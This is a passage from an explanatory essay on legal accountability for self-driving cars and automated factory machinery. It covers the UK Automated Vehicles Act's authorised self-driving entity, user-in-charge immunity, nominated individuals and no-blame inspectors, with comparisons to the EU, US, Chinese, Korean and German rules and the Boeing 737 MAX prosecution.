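A self-driving car commits a traffic infraction if, while the feature is engaged, it does something that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if a person were in control. Software has no intentions, so under section 44 the regulator must assume that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. Infractions are therefore limited to those that need no proof of intention or knowledge, such as speeding or running a red light.

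After an infraction, the regulator can act against the ASDE without showing that anyone in the company was careless. It can issue a compliance notice under section 34, ordering the company to make similar infractions less likely. It can also fine the company under section 36, order redress for road users, or vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. These measures are civil and regulatory, so the company does not get a criminal conviction for the way its car drove. A company that misleads the regulator about safety can commit a criminal offence, and a nominated individual can share that liability.

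The car case would test the scheme. Careless driving is a traffic offence in Britain, but hitting a pedestrian is not in itself an offence. A court judges carelessness against the standard of a competent and careful driver. The ASDE could argue that a human driver often needs a second or more to react, so its car did no worse than a person despite the 0.9 seconds the software lost. The regulator could reply that a careful driver who saw a man with a large box at the kerb would already have slowed down. If the regulator lost that argument, it could still act because the vehicle no longer satisfied the self-driving test, but it would need evidence about more than one crash.

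The size of the fines is also undecided. The act requires the government to set a maximum, and the Department for Transport has described three models from other laws:

- a share of turnover, such as the 10 per cent in the Gas Act
- a fixed sum, such as the £2 million in the Wireless Telegraphy Act
- the higher of the two, such as the £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover in the Data Protection Act

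For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, these would allow fines of up to £1 billion, £2 million and £400 million. The £2 million fine is only 0.02 per cent of turnover, so a company could treat it as a running cost. Suspension would probably matter more, since it can stop every car of a type from driving itself. The department intends the regulator to begin with advice and warnings because it believes companies share more information with a regulator that helps them learn. It may be right, but this approach makes the company's accountability depend heavily on how willing the regulator is to use its stronger powers.

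### The user-in-charge and the ten-second handover

Responsibility is harder to assign when a person is in the driver's seat. Under section 46, this person is the user-in-charge if an authorised feature is driving and the person could take control but has not. Section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences arising from how the vehicle drives. Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for everything else, so they need a licence and must be sober. The Department for Transport expects users-in-charge to stay awake and in the seat. They may look at the car's built-in screen but not a phone.

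Section 48 lists the exceptions. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the user-in-charge has chosen to leave. It does not protect someone who tampers with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it is not authorised to. Most importantly, the immunity ends when the car has properly signalled the person to take over and the time allowed has run out.

The act calls this request a transition demand. It sets no fixed period, but a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, and many countries have followed it. A newer UN draft lets the manufacturer choose the period but requires it to justify the choice in its safety case. For example, a car that may drive itself only on motorways is approaching its exit at 100 kilometres an hour. In ten seconds it will cover about 280 metres.

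| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | The car drives itself while the user-in-charge watches a film on the built-in screen | ASDE |
| 0 seconds | The car tells her to take over, and the screen switches off | ASDE |
| 0 to 10 seconds | The car must continue to drive safely and legally while she prepares | ASDE |
| 10 seconds | The car signals that the time is up, and she has not responded | Her immunity ends |
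| After 10 seconds, if the car stops as its authorisation requires | It slows down and comes to rest | User-in-charge, for her failure to take over; possibly the ASDE as well |
| After 10 seconds, if the car breaches that requirement | It swerves across a lane | ASDE; her immunity continues |

If she takes the wheel at six seconds, she becomes the driver and is responsible for what she does. But if the car had already drawn too close to a lorry and hits it at seven seconds, she commits no offence, provided she drove as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver. This rule prevents a company from escaping responsibility by handing over the controls just before a crash.

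The end of the user-in-charge's immunity does not automatically release the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) from responsibility. Whether there was a traffic infraction depends on whether the self-driving feature was still engaged, which in turn depends on the wording of the authorisation. If the feature remains engaged while the car comes to a stop, the regulator could act against the ASDE while a prosecutor considers the user-in-charge's conduct.

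In court, she would have to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had expired. She is unlikely to manage this without data from the car. If she raises enough evidence that the car failed to stop safely, the prosecution has to disprove that failure beyond reasonable doubt.

The scheme also covers a failure that the German supervisor's duties miss, where a car mislabels a pedestrian and sends no signal. The ASDE is responsible for the driving until the car issues a transition demand and the time allowed for taking over runs out.

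### What is in force in Britain

Most of this scheme is not yet operating. UK Parliament's online text of the act, updated to 12 June 2026, marks as prospective all of Part 1, which contains the self-driving test, the ASDE, the register, operator licensing and the sanctions. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement of safety principles. The consultation on the draft statement closed on 9 September 2026, and the government still had to consult on the authorisation process. There can be no user-in-charge without an authorised vehicle, so nobody currently has the immunity. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

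Some smaller parts of the UK's self-driving rules start earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software since 1 January 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May 2026, but the power to fine permit holders did not start at the same time. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" to market a vehicle to users in the United Kingdom unless the government has authorised or listed it as able to drive itself.

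For now, the older rule applies even to the most advanced cars. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 with a licensed driver in every car. The companies used the ordinary private-hire route, under which the driver stays legally responsible even while the software drives (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). At that time, no operator had completed the first stage of the driverless permit process in London.

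A driverless service in London would also need the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for the power to issue permits to be transferred to Transport for London, which can currently influence the decision only by giving or refusing consent. The dispute is about who should hold the company to account, and neither side proposes returning responsibility to the driver.

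### California, China and South Korea

California made the company responsible more directly. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Under a state law passed in 2024, which took effect on 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The notice goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the company's permits.

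The notice carries no fixed fine, so its force depends on what the department does with it. The department can suspend a company's driverless permits, as it did in October 2023 after a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian. That suspension took all of Cruise's driverless cars off California's streets. Britain's scheme gives the regulator more steps between a warning and a suspension, which should make it easier to respond to faults that are real but modest.

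Chinese rules have given the company a less direct role. In 2021 the Ministry of Public Security published a draft revision of the national Road Traffic Safety Law that would have the authorities determine the driver's and the system developer's responsibility in each case. A new draft followed in 2026. The city of Shenzhen has had its own rules since August 2022. When a car is at fault in a crash, the driver pays, or the owner or manager does if the car is fully driverless. Whoever pays can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

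Since 2020, South Korea's compensation law has also kept the vehicle's holder liable for injuries even when the car was driving itself, and the holder's insurer can reclaim the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective. Supporters point out that the injured person deals with a familiar insurer and does not have to prove anything about software. The debate is over whether this approach still makes sense for driverless cars, whose holders may have no more control than a passenger. The approach also leaves open who should face the criminal and administrative penalties that a human driver would have faced.

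In Shenzhen and South Korea the company may have to pay, but only if the owner or insurer thinks a claim for a defect is worth bringing. An insurer that would have to spend 200,000 euros on software experts to recover a 20,000-euro loss will often let the matter drop. The injured person still gets the money, but the company has less reason to fix the fault. Britain has a similar arrangement for compensation, in which the insurer pays first, but it also gives the ASDE duties to the regulator.

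### Machines and defective software in the European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation puts the main duties on the manufacturer and has no equivalent of the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE). The manufacturer is whoever makes a machine, or has one designed or made, and sells it under its own name or trademark. A firm that builds a machine for its own use also counts. The manufacturer must assess the risks, meet the safety requirements and declare that the machine conforms to them.

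The robot case could have three manufacturers. The first is the company that made the arm. The second is the integrator, which is the manufacturer of the installation because it joined the arm, cameras and conveyor so that they work as a whole. The third is the supplier of the detector, if it sells the detector separately. It would then be the manufacturer of a safety component, because the regulation treats software with a safety function as a product in its own right.

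A company can also become a manufacturer by making what the regulation calls a substantial modification to a machine already in use. This is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The new hazard or increased risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the machine's safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the whole machine if the change affects the safety of the whole. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

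The Sunday update came from the robot manufacturer, so it does not make the factory a manufacturer. The factory could count as one if it had installed another supplier's detector to reduce false stops. The condition about new protective measures leaves room for dispute. If a factory engineer raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the risk to workers would clearly increase, but the factory might argue that the machine needed only its old setting back, not a new protective device. If that argument succeeded, the factory would have only an employer's duties, even though it had made the machine more dangerous.

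The Machinery Regulation governs safety before and during sale, but not compensation, which falls under the new Product Liability Directive. Member states must write that directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. A robot arm sold in 2024 therefore stays under the old rules, although a software version released in 2027 may count as a new product.

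The new directive expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may in some cases presume a defect. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Under these rules, the robot's manufacturer could not avoid liability for such a defect by proving that the arm was safe when sold.

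Many software companies have no office in the European Union, so the directive provides a sequence of parties to sue:

1. The manufacturer of the product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that was integrated under the product manufacturer's control.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable as well.
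3. If there is neither, the claim can go to the fulfilment service provider, a business that stores, packs and ships goods for others.
4. If the injured person can identify none of these in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

An online marketplace can take the distributor's place if it presents the product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace is the seller. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market or into service counts as its manufacturer here too. The sequence is meant to leave the injured person with at least one business in the EU to sue, but that business may not have the money to pay damages, for example if it is a small importer of cheap robot arms.

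### Supply chains and the single designated entity

Both invented cases involve several companies rather than one, and each company can blame another. Each holds evidence that the others need, and its lawyers may advise it to hand over as little as possible. If every firm in a chain is partly responsible, an injured person may take years to find out which one to pursue, and each firm may spend more on its defence than on better tests.

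The British answer is to choose one company in advance. The act requires that there always be an ASDE, named in the register, though it need not be the carmaker or the software developer. When the car breaks a rule, the regulator can act without first tracing the fault to a camera, a map or a training set. The ASDE can recover its costs from a supplier under their contract, and because it will have to answer first, it has a reason to demand test results before it buys.

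The act leaves the ASDE one way to shift the blame, because the regulator cannot sanction it for an infraction wholly caused by a licensed operator's breach of its own duties. If a cleaner in the operator's depot leaves mud on a lidar and the car runs a red light, the ASDE will want to call this the operator's failure. But if the car should have detected the dirty sensor and stopped, its failure to do so contributed to the infraction, so the operator did not wholly cause it and the ASDE remains answerable.

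The Product Liability Directive instead makes each liable firm answerable for all the damage. If the robot's manufacturer and the detector's supplier are both liable, the worker can claim the whole sum from either, and the firms can settle later how to share it. This protects her better if one of them goes bankrupt. But it works only after an injury and only if she sues, whereas an ASDE has duties from the day the car is authorised. Machinery would benefit from both arrangements. A factory installation could have one registered company that answers for its safety software for as long as it runs, but the Machinery Regulation does not provide for this.

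Designation has its own weakness, because naming a company does not give it control over the software. A small integrator that buys a detector from a dominant supplier may be unable to see the training images or refuse an update. This puts it in much the same position as the Sunday contractor, except that it can decline to build the installation. The British tests of competence and financial standing are meant to keep out companies that could not do the job, but they will work only if the regulator asks what an applicant can change in the software it answers for.

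A penalty has a limited effect on even a capable company because a company is not a person. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine. The manager who released the update without a kneeling test may have moved to another firm by the time the fine is imposed, and the next manager will face the same pressure to cut false alarms.

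## The case for naming an individual inside the company

Employees who approve faulty software may pay nothing when their company is fined for it. Suppose a product manager gets a £15,000 bonus for releasing an update on time, but meeting the deadline means skipping another month of tests, which carries a 1 per cent chance of a £2 million fine. On average, skipping the tests costs the company £20,000 in fines and earns the manager £15,000. The company could change its bonuses, but it may not want to. Supporters of personal responsibility want the law to name someone inside the company who also has something to lose.

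A named individual has a reason to ask what the tests left out and the standing to say no. When an engineer objects at a release meeting, the others can go ahead without answering her. If the company cannot send its safety evidence to the regulator without her signature, they have to persuade her. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a rocket launch, where the controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The paper is mainly about the laboratories that build the most advanced AI, but it argues that hospitals, banks and manufacturers should work the same way.

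### Britain's nominated individual

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this idea to one task: giving the government accurate information about safety. The regulator cannot repeat every test a company has run, so it will depend on what the company tells it. In its summary of the proposals behind the act, the Scottish Law Commission warned that any lack of candour would undermine the process.

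Section 15 lets the government require an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), or a licensed operator of driverless journeys, to nominate an individual who is responsible for this information. The company needs that person's consent. The rules must also say when a nomination ends. The explanatory notes in the UK Parliament's online edition of the act give the example of someone who moves to another organisation, who should not have to answer for information they were not responsible for.

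The act requires an ASDE but leaves the government to decide whether to require a nominated individual. Section 15, like the rest of the scheme, is not yet in force, so nobody holds the position.

The nominated individual's liability depends on an offence by the company. Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information that the rules or an official notice require. The UK Parliament defined safety information as anything that would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Section 20 also makes it an offence to disobey a notice requiring information or an interview. The maximum prison sentence is two years under section 20 and five years under section 24.

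If the company commits one of these offences, section 26 provides that the person nominated for the information at the time commits it too. The prosecution does not have to show that she knew anything was wrong. Her defence is to prove that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the company's offence. The company has a similar defence, but even if it escapes conviction by proving its own diligence, she can still be convicted unless she proves hers.

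Some developers wanted prosecutors to have to prove knowledge or intent. In their 2022 report to the UK government, the law commissions replied that the nominated person knows what steps she took, whereas a prosecutor may struggle to show what she failed to do. They expected her to write those steps down before signing. For example, she could ask every test team for a signed list of its trials, compare the lists with the test track's bookings, and investigate any gaps.

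Section 27 covers senior managers, meaning people who play a significant role in deciding how to run the company or the part of it that the information concerns. They commit the company's offence only if they consent to it or connive in it, so carelessness is not enough. Connivance includes knowing what is going on and saying nothing, or suspecting something and deliberately not finding out.

To see how these rules fit together, suppose the company behind the driverless taxi has run 200 trials with people carrying large objects, and the software mistook the people for roadside signs in 14 of them. The regulator sends a notice asking for all pedestrian tests. The company sends everything except these trials, and six months later the taxi hits the man with the box.

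| Person | Conduct | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Left out the trials | Guilty unless it proves due diligence; faces a fine |
| Nominated individual | Signed the reply without asking for a full list of trials | Guilty, with little chance of a defence |
| Head of testing, a senior manager | Noticed the omission and let it pass | Guilty through connivance |
| Test engineer | Deleted the results to keep them from the regulator | Guilty of a separate offence that anyone can commit |
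| Finance director | Knew nothing about it | Not guilty |

If the company had sent all 200 results, the nominated individual would have committed no offence, even if the taxi had then hit the same man, because she is responsible for the information and not for the crash. The law commissions wanted companies to learn from mistakes without fear of blame, and reserved the criminal law for companies that hide them.

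### Can the 14-year offence reach her?

Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years when someone dies or suffers serious injury. The missing or false information must have concealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that kind of incident must have caused the harm. In the commissions' example, a company suppresses two tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, that reveal a problem with its sensors at night. The more serious offence applies if the same problem later makes the car hit a tree in the dark and kills the occupants, but not if the car crashes in daylight.

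The act does not say outright whether a nominated individual can commit this offence. Section 25(1) applies to a person who has committed the section 24 offence of giving false information or withholding information, and under section 26 the nominated individual commits that offence along with the company. Together, these sections seem to expose the nominated individual to the 14-year maximum. But the explanatory notes describe section 25(1) as an offence of the company or operator, and use "any person" only for section 25(2), which covers destroying, suppressing or altering information.

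Explanatory notes can help a court interpret an act but do not override its words. The history also supports the wider reading. The commissions recommended the more serious offence for nominated individuals as well as companies. The Department for Transport lists that offence among those for which it says nominated individuals and senior managers could go to prison. The trade news site TaxiPoint quotes a transport minister describing the duty on companies and their senior managers in similar terms. The wider reading therefore looks stronger, but no court has considered the question, and courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal penalty in favour of the accused. A nominated individual who deletes test results herself can certainly face 14 years in prison.

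Some companies objected to the more serious offence altogether. Mobileye, which makes driving technology, argued that how serious a crime is should depend on what the person intended and what information they left out, not on whether someone happened to get hurt. The commissions accepted that chance plays a part, but answered that without the offence, a death would create pressure to charge the company and its managers with manslaughter, which is less clearly defined and leaves more to the jury.

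### Accountable managers, directors and safety engineers

Airlines have long had a comparable post. European aviation rules require each airline to appoint an accountable manager, usually the chief executive, who must have the authority to ensure that the airline can finance and carry out all its activities in line with the rules. If the head of maintenance says the inspections need four more mechanics, the accountable manager cannot reply that somebody else controls the budget. The rules attach no special criminal offence to the post. By contrast, the British nominated individual could go to prison, but the act does not guarantee her a budget, staff or the power to delay a submission.

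British workplace law reaches directors through section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, under which a director or similar officer shares the company's guilt if the offence happened with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. The company's offence can be a failure to protect its workers, so a director may have to answer for the danger itself. Suppose the robot factory were in Britain, and its managing director had read two reports of people kneeling beside the arm and then refused to pay £9,000 for a fence. A prosecutor could charge her with neglect but would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The nominated individual of a self-driving company, by contrast, has to prove that she took care, although only on the balance of probabilities.

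The law commissions first planned to copy section 37 for self-driving companies. Developers replied that it would apply to the wrong people. Five AI pointed out that a finance chief has no direct responsibility for safety, and Wayve said that some of its most senior people were technical leads who managed nobody. Courts have also interpreted "manager" in such laws as someone who runs the whole company, which would leave out the head of a safety department. The commissions therefore widened the definition of a senior manager, but made only the nominated person liable for carelessness.

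Engineering standards assign responsibility to people who work closer to the machine. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, the discipline of making safety functions work reliably. It requires a company to appoint competent people to take responsibility for each stage of a safety system's life, and to analyse the effects of a change before making it. The robot's detector controls when the arm slows, so a manufacturer following the standard could not have sent out the new version as a routine update without first analysing its effects. The standard carries no penalties, but a court or regulator can ask who was appointed and what they signed.

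### A record of who decided

A job title does not show who made a particular decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the company start a written record of every consequential decision before acting on it, and add the outcome later. The record states who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it.

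For the invented robot case, the manufacturer's record of its decision to release the new detector might look like this:

| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Evidence | From the supplier's test engineer: false alarms fell from 40 a shift to 3. Of 12,000 test pictures of people, the new network missed 72 and the old one 96. In 60 of the pictures, the person is kneeling |
| Challenge | None |
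| Decision | The product manager for robot controllers released it as a routine update |
| Reversal | Possible: a factory can restore the old version in 20 minutes, but only with permission from the manufacturer's service desk |
| Outcome | On Tuesday the arm struck a kneeling worker. The manufacturer withdrew the version on Wednesday |

The share of people missed fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per cent, so the product manager could honestly say that the new version was better. But the 72 missed pictures could include all 60 of the kneeling people. Someone assigned to challenge the release would probably have asked for the kneeling results separately. The empty challenge entry would have been visible before the contractor arrived on Sunday. The record also suggests that the product manager is a better person to name than the contractor, since the product manager could have delayed the release and asked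 the supplier for more tests.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the release going ahead, and that nobody may punish the challenger for objecting. They compare this with the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory. The record must also cover the earlier decisions that shaped the release, which here would include the supplier's choice of pictures. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary naming the person who decided but not the people who objected.

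After a serious accident, reviewers would judge how the person made the decision, not how it turned out. If the product manager had asked for 500 more pictures of kneeling people and the network had missed only one, the record would help defend her even if the arm later hit someone. The record would count against her if she had ignored a warning about kneeling workers without giving a reason.

The proposal is untested. Its authors say that the theories they draw on explain the design but do not establish that it will work. Three of the four also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. They describe one likely failure, in which a company writes down the objections after deciding, so the record looks complete although nobody had a chance to change the decision.

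### The prosecution of Mark Forkner

The main objection to naming an individual is that the company will have a scapegoat ready when something goes wrong. Critics often cite the case of Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people, and investigators linked both to MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

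According to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, Forkner's job was to make sure the simulators behaved like the aircraft, and to recommend to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) what training pilots needed and what the manuals should contain. He did not design MCAS. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* announced charges that he had deceived the FAA group that evaluated the aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that the court dismissed two of the six counts before the trial.

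On 23 March 2022, the jury acquitted Forkner of the remaining charges in less than two hours. It apparently accepted his defence that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes that made MCAS more powerful (AVweb, *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*). One juror told reporters that the case looked more like a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication" (*Flying*). Richard Reed, a former FAA engineer, called Forkner a scapegoat and "a small tooth on a small cog", but also said he was "certainly not innocent".

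At the time of the verdict, Forkner was the only person prosecutors had charged over the MAX (Reuters, 2022). The Justice Department had said in 2021 that senior management did not facilitate the misconduct. Boeing had agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement. The Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* criticises prosecutors for pursuing a fairly mid-level employee while senior officers and board members escaped.

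The case supports part of the objection. Prosecutors found it easier to build a case against the man who wrote to the regulator than against the people who changed the software or set the schedule. But his acquittal shows only that prosecutors failed to prove he meant to deceive. He may still have been careless. The law also had not named him in advance as the person who had to collect the facts.

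Under British law, if Boeing had been an ASDE and Forkner its nominated individual, he would have had to show that he took reasonable steps to find out what the engineers had changed, for example by requiring them to report every change to MCAS before he signed anything. Saying that they never told him would not have been enough. A company that knew this would have reason to make the engineers report to him. But an individual without the authority to demand those reports would be at greater risk of conviction than Forkner was, because the prosecution would not have to prove intent.

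The act may even increase the risk of scapegoating, because its stricter rule falls on the nominated individual, who may have less power over the schedule than the chief executive. A chief executive who sets an impossible deadline and never asks about the tests is probably only careless, and carelessness does not make a senior manager liable. But a nominated individual who misses a test result under that deadline has to prove that she took every reasonable precaution.

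### Does personal liability make products safer?

There is more support for the idea than evidence that it works. Of the 73 people and organisations that answered the law commissions' question about the proposed offences, 49 agreed and one disagreed outright. Many thought criminal penalties would protect safety and create trust, but they were predicting the effects of a law that did not yet exist.

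The effect would be hard to measure even after the law starts. Suppose an industry has 20 serious injuries a year and a new personal offence prevents a tenth of them. The annual average falls to 18, but chance moves the yearly total up or down by about four. Separating the effect from chance with reasonable confidence would take nearly 40 years of figures from each side of the change, and many other things would have changed by then. Researchers could learn more quickly from intermediate measures, such as how often a nominated individual delays a submission or how many faults companies report before a crash.

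Naming an individual may also have some harmful effects. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people with too much personal exposure choose the decision that is easiest to defend, giving the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A nominated individual might delay a useful update because nobody can blame her for the accidents it would have prevented. She might also send the regulator every file the company has, since the act punishes leaving information out but not hiding it among other documents. The commissions considered this problem but decided against making a badly organised safety case a crime, and suggested instead that the regulator refuse it and ask for a better one.

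### What has to come with the name

The best reply to the scapegoat objection is that a company should not be able to give someone responsibility without the power to carry it out. Naming a person does not give her the information, authority, independence or time to intervene, all of which Rosenbacke and colleagues say she needs to control a decision.

If a safety case rests on 4,000 test results and each takes five minutes to check, the named individual would need more than eight weeks of full-time work to check them all herself. She therefore needs staff who report to her and access to the original data. She also needs the right to hold back a submission she does not believe, and protection from dismissal if she uses that right.

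A company needs a candidate's consent to nominate her, which gives her some power to bargain over the terms. She has less if she expects to lose a promotion, or her job, for refusing. The law commissions expected the regulator to reject a safety case if the person who signed it was too junior, but the act sets no minimum seniority. The government could still set one in the regulations. It could also require the company to give the nominated individual control over the money and staff she needs, as aviation rules do for accountable managers.

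## The case for compensation and investigation without blame

Even a nominated individual with staff, money and the right to delay a submission has a reason to keep quiet about a mistake, because admitting it could help convict her. Supporters of a no-blame approach would therefore compensate the injured person and look for the cause without first deciding who was at fault.

An injured person needs money for rent and treatment within weeks, but a court may take years to decide whether a classifier was defective. Engineers need to find out what went wrong just as quickly. After the robot accident, only the contractor knows that nobody knelt during the Sunday test. If the contractor says so, the supplier knows at once what to look for. A contractor who expects to be prosecuted is more likely to say the test went normally and call a lawyer, and the supplier may then spend weeks looking for the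 wrong fault, such as a loose cable.

### How the insurer pays first

Britain already has the compensation half of this approach for self-driving cars. Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, in force since 21 April 2021, makes the insurer liable when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective, whereas someone hit by a human driver normally has to prove negligence.

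Suppose the driverless taxi hit the man with the box in Britain. His claim might look like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pain and a permanently stiff leg | £24,000 |
| Lost wages | £11,000 |
| Physiotherapy | £4,000 |
| The television in the box | £1,000 |
| Full loss | £40,000 |
| Reduction of 25 per cent because he stepped out without looking | −£10,000 |
| The insurer pays | £30,000 |

The insurer might argue that he stepped out so late that the car did not cause the accident. The act does not say how badly a car has to drive before it counts as a cause, but it covers accidents that the car only partly caused. Because the software lost 0.9 seconds, the argument would probably be about how much to reduce his compensation. A court decides this by treating the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's own fault and weighing it against the man's fault.

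Once the insurer has settled with the man, anyone else who was liable to him is liable to the insurer to the same extent. The insurer has two years to sue. It could sue the carmaker for a defect, for example, or another driver for negligence. If a court held the carmaker liable but thought a 15 per cent reduction was fair, the carmaker would owe £34,000, and the insurer would have to pass the extra £4,000 to him.

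An insurer may not think a single £30,000 claim is worth pursuing. But an insurer that covers a fleet and has paid 40 such claims for the same fault has £1.2 million at stake. It can also raise the fleet's premium without suing anyone, which gives the operator a reason to demand better software.

The victim is also protected from the car owner's mistakes. If an owner skips an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, her policy may exclude her own injuries. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, and can then reclaim the money from the owner if the policy allows it.

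The scheme's weak point is that compensation depends on whether the car was driving itself. If it was, the insurer pays both the pedestrian and the person in the driver's seat. If she was driving, the pedestrian has to prove that she was negligent, and an ordinary policy pays nothing for her own injuries. Often only the car's data can show whether it was driving itself. The law commissions recommended a legal duty to give insurers this data, but the 2024 act only allows the government to impose one through authorisations and operator licences. The Department for Transport is considering such a duty, along with a rule that companies keep the data for 39 months. That would cover the three years an injured person has to sue, plus three months to retrieve the records.

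The compensation scheme covers only vehicles that the transport secretary has listed as self-driving. It excludes taxis whose licensed driver still has to watch the road. Companies can now apply to run cars without a safety driver under the UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), and the law firm Shoosmiths notes that every pilot vehicle must be on the list. In October 2026 the London Assembly Transport Committee reported that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe, so British insurers have had little chance to show how quickly they would pay.

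### German keepers and injured workers

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper, meaning the person or company that runs the vehicle and pays for it, is liable when its operation injures someone, regardless of who was driving or whether anyone was careless. Only force majeure, such as a freak natural event, excuses the keeper. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

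An injured pedestrian needs no data about whether a human or a computer was in control, because the same rule applies to both. The law normally limits the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries to 5 million euros per accident, but doubles this limit for automated driving. The person at the wheel, however, usually cannot use keeper liability to claim for her own injuries.

Factories have had compensation without blame for much longer. Germany passed its accident insurance law in 1884. Employers pay into industry funds, which cover an injured worker's treatment and replace part of her income even if she was careless. In return, she generally cannot sue her employer unless it injured her on purpose, and she gets no damages for pain. American states adopted similar bargains in the early twentieth century. In Britain, by contrast, a worker with a lasting disability can claim a state benefit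 without proving fault and can still sue her employer.

In the robot case, the German bargain would protect the factory but not the detector's supplier. The fund could pay the worker and then pursue the supplier, which chose pictures that left out people like her. The bargain also weakens the factory's financial reason to buy a fence, since one broken shoulder may hardly change its contributions to the fund. German law partly corrects this by letting the fund reclaim its costs from a grossly negligent employer.

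### Inspectors who may not assign blame

Compensating the man with the box does not explain why the software classified him as a roadside sign. Part 3 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors whose main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles. Under section 61, that purpose does not include establishing blame or liability.

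The inspectors may investigate any incident that caused damage or could have done, which includes near misses, but they do not have to. A company cannot avoid them by giving up its authorisation, because their powers also cover vehicles that used to be authorised. Those powers are wide:

- **Information:** they can require anyone to hand over information or objects, or to leave them untouched (section 63).
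- **Premises:** they can search buildings, operate computers and seize equipment if recording it would not be enough. They need a warrant unless waiting for one would undermine the investigation (section 64).
- **Roads:** they can stop or redirect traffic (section 65).
- **Police:** they can require officers to share evidence and to let them interview a witness first, even one suspected of a crime (section 67).

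Anyone who obstructs an inspector or knowingly gives a false answer can go to prison for up to two years. The department expects inspectors to rely on cooperation and use compulsion as a last resort.

Ordinary crashes will probably be investigated less thoroughly. The UK government's *Road Safety Strategy* promises a Road Safety Investigation Branch for Great Britain. When ministers first announced such a branch, Auto Express reported that it would work from police reports and send nobody to the scene.

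Inspectors must report their findings to the transport secretary. Under section 68, a report may contain facts from which readers could infer blame, but not opinions about who is to blame. In the car case, inspectors could write that the developer had few training examples of people carrying large objects, and that the car would have stopped in time if the label had been right. They could not add that the developer was negligent. Their recommendations would not be binding.

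Section 73 makes it an offence for inspectors, or anyone who gets unpublished information from them, to disclose or misuse that information without legal authority. The department also plans to keep the inspectors' evidence from the regulator that can fine companies. Inspectors may still use material the regulator has already collected, so a company doesn't have to answer the same request twice.

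The act leaves the most important protection to regulations, which may determine whether courts can admit the inspectors' reports and evidence. Until the government makes those regulations, an engineer cannot know whether her answers could be used against her or her employer, so she has good reason to consult a lawyer before speaking.

Cars in the pilot scheme are on the 2018 act's list, but the inspectors' powers apply only to vehicles authorised under the 2024 act, and there are none yet. If a pilot car hits someone before the full scheme starts, the insurer has to pay, but no inspector has the power to investigate.

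### Air accidents and just culture

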